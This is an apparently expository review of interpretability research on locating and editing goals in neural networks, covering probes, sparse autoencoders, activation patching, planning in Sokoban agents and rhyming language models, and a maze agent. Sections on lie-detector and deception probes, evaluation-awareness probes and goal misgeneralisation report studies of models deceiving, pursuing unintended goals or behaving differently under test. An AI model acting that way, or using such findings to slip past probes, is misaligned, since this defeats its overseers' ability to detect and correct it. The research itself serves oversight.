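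A baseline that doesn't use the model shows whether the answer can be predicted from the text alone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier that used only word frequencies did significantly worse than the probe. Gilg and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder (a network that turns a text into a vector summarising its content). Their probes on the models' own activations did better. If the two had scored the same, the models might still have represented their preferences, but the probes' scores would not have been evidence of it.

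Researchers can compare a direction with random ones to rule out luck. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds each direction from just 16 pairs of prompts, so a good result could easily be an accident. The paper therefore scores the same texts along random directions and uses the best result as the baseline. Researchers who steer with a vector can also try a random vector of the same length, to check whether any change of that size to the activations would have the same effect. When Gilg and colleagues tried this, the random vector had no effect on the model's choices.

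In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a second probe on labels randomly assigned to words, and subtracted its score from that of the probe trained on the real labels. This removes whatever a probe can achieve by memorising a label for each word.

A probe can pass all of these tests and still track a confound, a property that accompanies the concept throughout the data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats, which also differ in format. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark-style questions, one such probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It also classified none of a set of informally worded test prompts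 as tests. A second probe, trained on tests and real requests in both formats, misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified all of the informal tests. However, its training data included all four kinds of prompt, so it may partly have learned to recognise the datasets they came from.

### Which honesty?

Researchers can only remove confounds they have thought of, and the most likely confounds for a goal concept are closely related concepts. A model might have one feature for whether it is being honest, another for whether the text is about honesty, and a third for whether the user would call an answer honest. Examples of an assistant correctly answering a plain question can't separate these features, because the correct answer is also what the user wanted and what the instructions required.

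*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which two candidate concepts agree on every training example, a situation Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so training a probe on either label gives the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of x on one label has an AUROC of 1 − x on the other.

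Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play this game by reinforcement learning. A truth probe trained only on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable from them rather than hidden or lost, although this probe also had about twice as many examples. Testing on more ally trials wouldn't have revealed the first probe's failure on rival trials. In a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified new ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

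Probes proposed as lie detectors have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight of them on cases where truth doesn't coincide with a related concept. In one test, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but disobeys the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is false but obeys it. Other tests make the false answer the more likely one, or describe a character who believes it. In the persona test, true and false answers both follow an instruction to play someone like a flat-earther. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

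| What the probe was trained on | Persona | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

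In the obedience column, only one of the earlier probes scored above chance, and it often ranked answers backwards on the other tests. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, whose training data included questions that the model had been ordered to answer falsely. They designed it to avoid these confounds, so its perfect scores are unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the persona test is better evidence. They doubt that they have found every confound. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the likelihood, belief and obedience tests but only 0.171 on the persona test.

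Some probes also confuse deceiving with reproducing deceptive text. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes tests of published deception probes on harmless material. The probes often gave false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant who didn't know modern facts, or translating someone else's deceptive line.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes track truth or what the user expects. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user would expect false statements, and they counted those statements as honest. On these examples, a probe that tracked only truth would score near 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored around 0.55, so they tracked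 neither cleanly. These probes were about as bad at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

A probe trained on all the kinds of honesty together did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues concluded that models have both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe may find a mixture of them. The mixture depends on the examples. A developer looking for the features that represent a goal of honesty must therefore choose examples in which honesty and related concepts lead to different answers, and decide the right answer for each.

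### The pointer resolution problem

Better examples help only if the model has the intended concept. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that people value things as they appear in their own picture of the world, and that parts of this picture may match nothing outside it. For example, someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy. A model that understands the world better than this person would have no variable for how happy ghosts actually are. The concept of a tree is more likely to be a natural abstraction.

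Wentworth also imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. If a massacre doesn't appear in the pictures, people won't rank that world lower, and the AI may conclude that they only want massacres kept out of the news. Labelled examples for a probe have the same weakness. If the people labelling them can't tell a good outcome from one that merely looks good, both concepts will have the same label in every example, as in Jayabahu's game.

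Jozdien's *The Pointer Resolution Problem* illustrates the problem of fuzzy concepts with an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. The altruist probably cares about something like moral status, and "soul" is only a rough term for it. Jozdien worries that networks learn concepts only as precisely as training requires. A rough concept may work as a goal for a while, but as the model learns more, it could sharpen the concept in several ways, and the edit doesn't determine which.

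Ying and colleagues found evidence that a model's representations of such concepts change with further training. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the version trained further as a chat assistant. The chat training had changed how one kind of honesty related to the others, so a direction found before that training might have covered less of the intended concept afterwards.

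*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggests building a target from several of the model's concepts. In simple cases, this could be done by adding or subtracting vectors. A researcher who had both vectors could subtract the length vector (2, 4) from the contaminated vector (3, 5) to get the honesty vector (1, 1). Other combinations can't be written as weighted sums. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit is the called-for answer if the speaker is an ally and the opposite if the speaker is a rival. No weighted sum of "the called-for answer" and "the speaker is a rival" gives the true bit in both cases, so the researcher would need a component that computes the combination.

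Wentworth's guess that user intention is easier to express than human values fits Jozdien's point about precision. In training, a chat model needs a good idea of what the user wants for almost every reply, but it rarely needs a complete account of human values. The obedience results also suggest that something close to user intention is prominent in the activations, since so many probes picked it up by accident. But following the wording of an instruction differs from doing what the user meant, and a researcher would need another set of examples to separate the two.

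### How far to trust a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder could in principle find features related to a concept that nobody had thought to test for. This works only if its features reflect the model rather than accidents of the autoencoder's training. One check is to train the autoencoder again from different random starting weights and see which features appear again. Two features usually count as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, which allows them to be about 45 degrees apart.

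Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. In their own tests on a small model, Pythia-70m, 64% of features appeared in all three runs when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. All three runs used the same data order, which probably made their features easier to match. Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which features would recur, with an AUROC of 0.87, so a researcher may be able to screen a candidate goal feature without retraining the autoencoder.

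Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 runs on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about fragments of words and punctuation, which is mildly encouraging, since a goal feature should be broader than that.

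The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. If a goal concept lies in such a region, the vector an editor gets for it will depend on the run. Editing the whole region might then be safer than editing one vector, though it could affect other concepts there.

A dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately isn't necessarily more consistent between runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several methods on Pythia-160M. In one setting, the method with the best reconstruction (0.96 out of 1) had a consistency of 0.51, while the method with the worst reconstruction (0.84) had the highest consistency, 0.82. The gap was much smaller on the paper's other measure of consistency. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a theoretical concern that activations determine a unique set of feature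 strengths only under certain conditions, such as that no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. Researchers know little about whether trained autoencoders meet these conditions.

Completeness looks like the bigger problem. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could count how many an autoencoder found. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Real activations may be easier or harder, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the feature a developer wants.

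Korznikov and colleagues also built autoencoders with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values. On real activations, these scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature, and failing to find a feature for a goal doesn't show that the model lacks one.

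## Tracing the circuits that turn a goal into action

Even if a dictionary contains a feature for the chosen goal, the model may never act on it. An editor also needs to know which parts of the network use the feature to produce behaviour. Researchers look for these parts by changing the activations in one place and measuring what changes further along.

### Removing, swapping and tracing

The simplest change is ablation, which switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero. If a model can no longer do a task after researchers ablate an attention head, its performance on those inputs depends on the head. They still don't know what the head contributed. Zeros can also put later layers in a state they never met in training, which may be enough to make them fail. A missing effect is ambiguous too, because other components sometimes act as backups, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda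 (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from a run on a different input. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher records the output of one component on this prompt, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the recorded output inserted. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries enough information to change the answer. That information might be "Eiffel Tower", "France" or just "say Paris next". A prompt about the language spoken near the Colosseum could help distinguish these, because only "say Paris next" would still produce "Paris".

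The two inputs should differ only in the property under study, and controls also help. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) patched activations to change the rhyme of a poem. As controls, they inserted zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect depended on what the patched activations contained.

Researchers can patch a single path to find out which later component uses a feature. They run the model with the feature's activation swapped and record the output of the component they suspect. Then they run the original prompt, replacing only that component's output with the recorded one. If the behaviour still changes, at least part of the effect travels through that component.

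Attribution graphs show how much each active feature raises or lowers later ones on a particular prompt. Researchers build them with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a transformer's MLP layers from their input, using only a few features at a time. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, treat it as a hypothesis and test it by editing features in the original. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a head attends to one word and not another.

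### When patching a direction misleads

A feature rarely fills a whole component, so researchers often patch only along its direction. If v has length 1, a is the current activation and a* is the one from the other run, the patched activation is

a′ = a + (v·a* − v·a)v

Makelov and colleagues found that this can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use v. They explain the problem with a tiny network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units, with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

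y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Unit 1 follows the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only unit 3 carries the input through to the output. If a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from x = 5 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along v. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0), and the hidden activations become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network's normal output for x = 5, as if the researcher had found where the network stores x.

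The patch worked because v combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant one, which affects the output but never varies. Patching along v let the variation in unit 1 switch on unit 2. Patching all of units 1 and 2 would have given (5, 0, 1) and left the output at 1, so comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component can expose the problem.

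Makelov and colleagues reported the same thing in GPT-2. Their prompt mentions Mary and John, then stops as John is handing milk to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They called this an interpretability illusion and argued that it should be common in MLP layers, because many directions in a layer's activations don't affect its output. They expected patches to the residual stream to be less vulnerable to the illusion, and they confirmed a direction there by checking how other components wrote and read it.

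In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested each direction by removing the part that the output weights ignore and patching along the rest. If the effect shrank a lot, they counted the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to unit 3, which obviously carries the signal. Patching along the whole direction, (0, 0, 1), gives 5, but patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8, so the test would count this correct direction as illusory too.

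The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales this part to length 1, which they expected to make the effect look even more illusory. In this network, rescaling makes the effect look less illusory, because the patch gives 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions, which supports the reply's main point in a different way.

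The reply also disputed the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the MLP directions switched the model's answer to the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues saw this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the gap between the two names' scores, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. The dispute seems to have been friendly, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024.

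An edit to a model's goal that works through a dormant pathway may change the outputs researchers test, but it leaves the model's usual pathway in place. It also gives researchers little reason to expect the same effect in new situations.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed work on how a trained agent turns plans into actions concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

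The network, DRC, comes from a 2019 study by Arthur Guez and colleagues. It is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one move to the next, and each of its three layers runs three times per move. It learned by trial and error, without being given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. Guez and colleagues suspected that it planned anyway, partly because it solved more levels when made to wait before its first move.

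Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans in the network's internal state, which has the same grid layout as the board, with 32 activations per layer for every square. They trained linear probes on the activations at a square to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than others trained on the picture of the board, so they weren't just computing the moves themselves.

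When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that the network extended several routes at once, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, it first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

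They then tested whether the routes cause the agent's moves. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In half of the levels the agent chose its own path, and in the other half it chose where to push a box. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction's vector to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length, over 200 levels of each kind.

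| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between vectors, so part of the effect in these levels may come from just disturbing the short route. The probes' vectors still did much better in every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded route also changed to the long one, so the agent had formed a different plan and carried it out.

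Those tests used simple levels designed for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult levels. Their probe for box directions could predict pushes 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. Edits made with this probe changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have trapped the box, which the agent tended to avoid. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted any case where the agent could be made to push the box in one of the three other directions without trapping it. Edits made with the probe for the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count.

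### Path channels and the question of search

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they did not need probes. Each layer's state has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. In many channels, a high number means something like "a box on this square will move right". The researchers call these path channels and found 59 of them among the network's 96 channels.

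To check the labels, the researchers wiped what a channel had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute it from the current board. Unlike ordinary ablation, this lets the channel keep doing its short-term work. Wiping the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Wiping a random set of 37 path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases.

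The network builds its routes with kernels, small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. If a box stands three squares to the left of a target, the first kernels raise the "move right" channel next to the box and next to the target. Others extend that activation by one square on each pass, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two pieces meet. The kernels that carry a route around corners are weaker, so the network favors straight routes where possible. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along any route that runs into them and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of the kernels to strengthen them by a factor of 1.4, which let the network, trained on 10×10 boards, solve a 40×40 level. They found the same kinds of structure in four other networks they trained separately.

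When two routes are possible, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, one became slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

All three papers agree that the network represents plans and that these plans cause its actions, but they disagree about whether it searches. Bush and colleagues describe a parallel search from both ends that also evaluates plans, as when the network abandons a blocked route. The 2024 paper defines search more strictly, as generating several full or partial plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. That team looked for a value for each plan in the activations, didn't find one, and concluded with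 low confidence that the network doesn't search in this sense.

The 2025 paper describes a mechanism for choosing between routes and suggests that the strength of a path channel works somewhat like a value. But this strength doesn't reflect the route's length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training. The network tends to take short routes mainly because they connect to the target sooner and suppress competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues were able to use this to make it take the longer of two paths. The network therefore considers alternatives and settles on one, but there's little evidence that it first estimates how good each complete plan would be.

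The 2025 paper also calls the network a mesa-optimiser, the term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for a trained network that runs its own optimiser. The case that the network plans internally is strong, but it's less clear that it has an internal objective separate from the mechanism that plans routes between boxes and targets. Anyone trying to give the network a different objective would need such a separate objective to replace.

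### Planned rhymes in language models

In language models, the best-known evidence of planning comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model was considering rhymes before it wrote the second line, rather than looking for one only at the end.

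When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had been promoting the comparison that begins with "like". The researchers also suppressed both planned words and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made the model more likely to end the line with "green", but only when they made the edit at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" put that word at the end of the line in 70% of cases.

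Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether Claude hadn't planned or their transcoder had missed the features. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because Claude is a closed model, and several groups have since looked for planning in open models.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans a word only if its representation of that word causes it both to write the word later and to write earlier words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but this isn't planning in their sense because the model would write "is" next anyway.

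"Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" is a better test, because the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. In models from the Qwen-3 family, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. The features had almost no effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose by default. Only the largest model they analysed this way, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably, but the features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters choose it.

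Couplets gave weaker results. At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. The rest of the second line changed too, but the new wording made the new rhyme no more likely than the old wording did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models choose a rhyme in advance but do little to prepare for it. However, they kept steering towards the new rhyme while comparing the two wordings, which could have hidden a small benefit from the new wording.

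Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more positive. They steered 23 open models by adding a vector at a single token, computed as the difference between the mean activations for lines with different rhymes. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a vector for words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word and asked the model to complete the rest. If "bathed in a golden" still leads to "light" with no rhyme to match, the model had written towards that ending. The models completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. The effect was weaker in small models, but they found some evidence of it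 in every model, down to 1 billion parameters.

The position where the edit works varies between models. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui found a similar pattern by patching. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, though they used only five pairs of prompts, so the uncertainty range is wide (48% to 78%). In every other model they tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, even though probes could detect the upcoming rhyme there in the largest models. Researchers have had similar failures when patching language-model agents.

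The location of an edit affects how to interpret it. The next line has to rhyme with the last word of the first line. An edit at that word may change the model's representation of it, and the model may then find a rhyme for the changed word in the usual way. In the coffee example, that would be a change to a belief. An edit at the line break is more likely to affect something the model has computed itself.

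In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the information that reaches the line break to five attention heads. Patching any one of these heads had no measurable effect, so testing them individually would have missed their role. Patching the top three together also had no measurable effect, but patching just the path through all five produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, almost as often as replacing the whole residual stream.

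*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines lookahead beyond a single line, using 2,000 stories written by four models. The researchers labelled the main events by whether they changed a character, a relationship or the world of the story. Probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. They beat predictions from the text so far only for the next event, so much of the longer-range success may reflect what any reader could guess. Steering along the probe's direction for relationship events changed how many of them OLMo-3.1-32B wrote, but the same method didn't give the researchers this control in Gemma-4-31B, where the probes were more accurate.

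### Is there a goal to replace?

In Wentworth's proposal, an editor changes the goal and the search finds new means to it. The "rabbit" and "green" injections come closest to this. The first lines of the poems were about moonlight, rain and boxes of books, and each time the model wrote a different sentence that ended in the injected word. It did so with "green" even though that broke the rhyme. But the model would normally choose the last word of a line as a means to writing a couplet, so in Wentworth's terms the injected word is a subgoal, and he wanted to set the outermost goal.

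The circuits also seem task-specific. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry much of the information about a planned rhyme to later words, but these heads contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, wherever it helps them most in training. If they are right, replacing the target of one circuit would leave the others unchanged.

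The Sokoban edits changed the agents' routes but apparently not their goals. Bush and colleagues' agent still put every box on a target, but took a longer path. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing their agent on the difficult levels, it usually found a better plan right away. They also trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, the closest thing in these experiments to a readable goal. Edits with this probe had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time.

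The points where the network starts its backward routes look more promising to edit. The network's first layers place activations next to targets, and the kernels extend a route from wherever such activations appear. If an editor added the same activations around an empty square, the network might plan a way to push a box there. That could still be a change of belief, with the agent treating the square as a target, much as researchers have redirected a maze-solving agent by editing where it represents the cheese. To change the agent's goal to putting boxes somewhere other than on targets, an editor would probably have to change the weights that respond to targets and the signals that determine where a route stops.

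## Changing the goals of small trained agents

The Sokoban agents always had the same goal, so it is hard to distinguish their goal from their planning. An agent that has learned several goals, or the wrong one, is more informative because researchers can observe which goal it pursues and then try to change that.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The red-door agent was imaginary, but in 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported real cases, including a simulated mouse that learned to solve mazes in which the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to the corner anyway.

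Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, and that heading for the corner is a bad way to get the cheese in only 2% of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner does perfectly in the other 98%, so its average return is at most 0.02 below the best possible. If training only gets within 0.02 of the best, it may produce this mouse. In general, a policy with the wrong goal can pass whenever

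α ≤ ε

where α is the share of training mazes that tell the two goals apart and ε is how far short of the best the training may fall.

Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent's regret is largest. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in maze θ and the return of the agent's policy π:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so training keeps going back to those mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the mazes. Current algorithms only approximate this training, and in the team's experiments they reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it.

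The goals an agent ends up with can be quite orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes such as a red cross. They trained 96 of these agents on one object and then on another. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. They then gave every object a score, so that

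P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on two objects still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them, so some of an agent's old goal will probably survive retraining towards a new one. However, the scores only summarise behaviour, and an agent's choices could fit them well even if the agent contained no list of scores.

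### The maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of Langosco's mouse agents. The agent is a convolutional network, which processes an image through a series of grids, with 3.5 million weights in 15 layers. At each move, it receives an image of the whole maze and gives a probability for each direction and for standing still. It has no memory of earlier moves. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right.

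Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, with blocks from 1×1 to 15×15. The networks trained with the two smallest blocks never pursued cheese outside the top-right area, while the 5×5 network sometimes did. This is roughly what one would expect, since a mouse doesn't need to look for cheese that is always in the corner itself.

Mini and colleagues studied the mouse's choices in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three features of the maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse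 was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger.

It is surprising that straight-line distance to the cheese matters at all, because the mouse has to walk along corridors, and cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, as shard theory had led them to expect. The evidence for this feature is thin, though. The regression was still right 81.7% of the time without it, and its effect was close to zero in five of the 13 networks they compared. The distance from the cheese to the corner contributed most to the regression's accuracy, which fell to 75.9% without it. That is still good evidence that the mouse's choice depends on context.

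About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and picked out 11 whose high values move when the cheese moves. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ.

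Over 200 mazes, patching the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases. Patching from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. The result was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The patches changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place, while patching 11 other channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues pointed out that this kind of average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

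They then tried to send the mouse to squares they chose. In channel 55, one of the 11 channels, they set the single activation at the grid point corresponding to the target square to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often, but not always, went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Some squares were much harder to send it to than others.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to take each step of the shortest path to the target. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

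P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps. On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with one activation in each of the 11 channels set to +1.0. The geometric mean makes short and long paths comparable, but it gives a higher number than the probability of following the whole path. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 per step, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It could still reach the target after a wrong turn.

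Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they hadn't found. Real cheese affects all of them, whereas even the 11-channel edit leaves the rest of the network processing a maze without cheese. This also fits the finding that editing 11 channels worked better than editing one, with a much smaller change to each. Scores also fell as the target moved further from the path to the top-right corner. The edited mouse therefore keeps much of its old preference for that corner, which the edit has to overcome.

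### Does the mouse want something new?

The team first described this work in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The post called the channels a "motivational API", meaning a set of controls for the agent's motivations. A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's belief about where the cheese is rather than its motivation, so the channel might just hold that belief.

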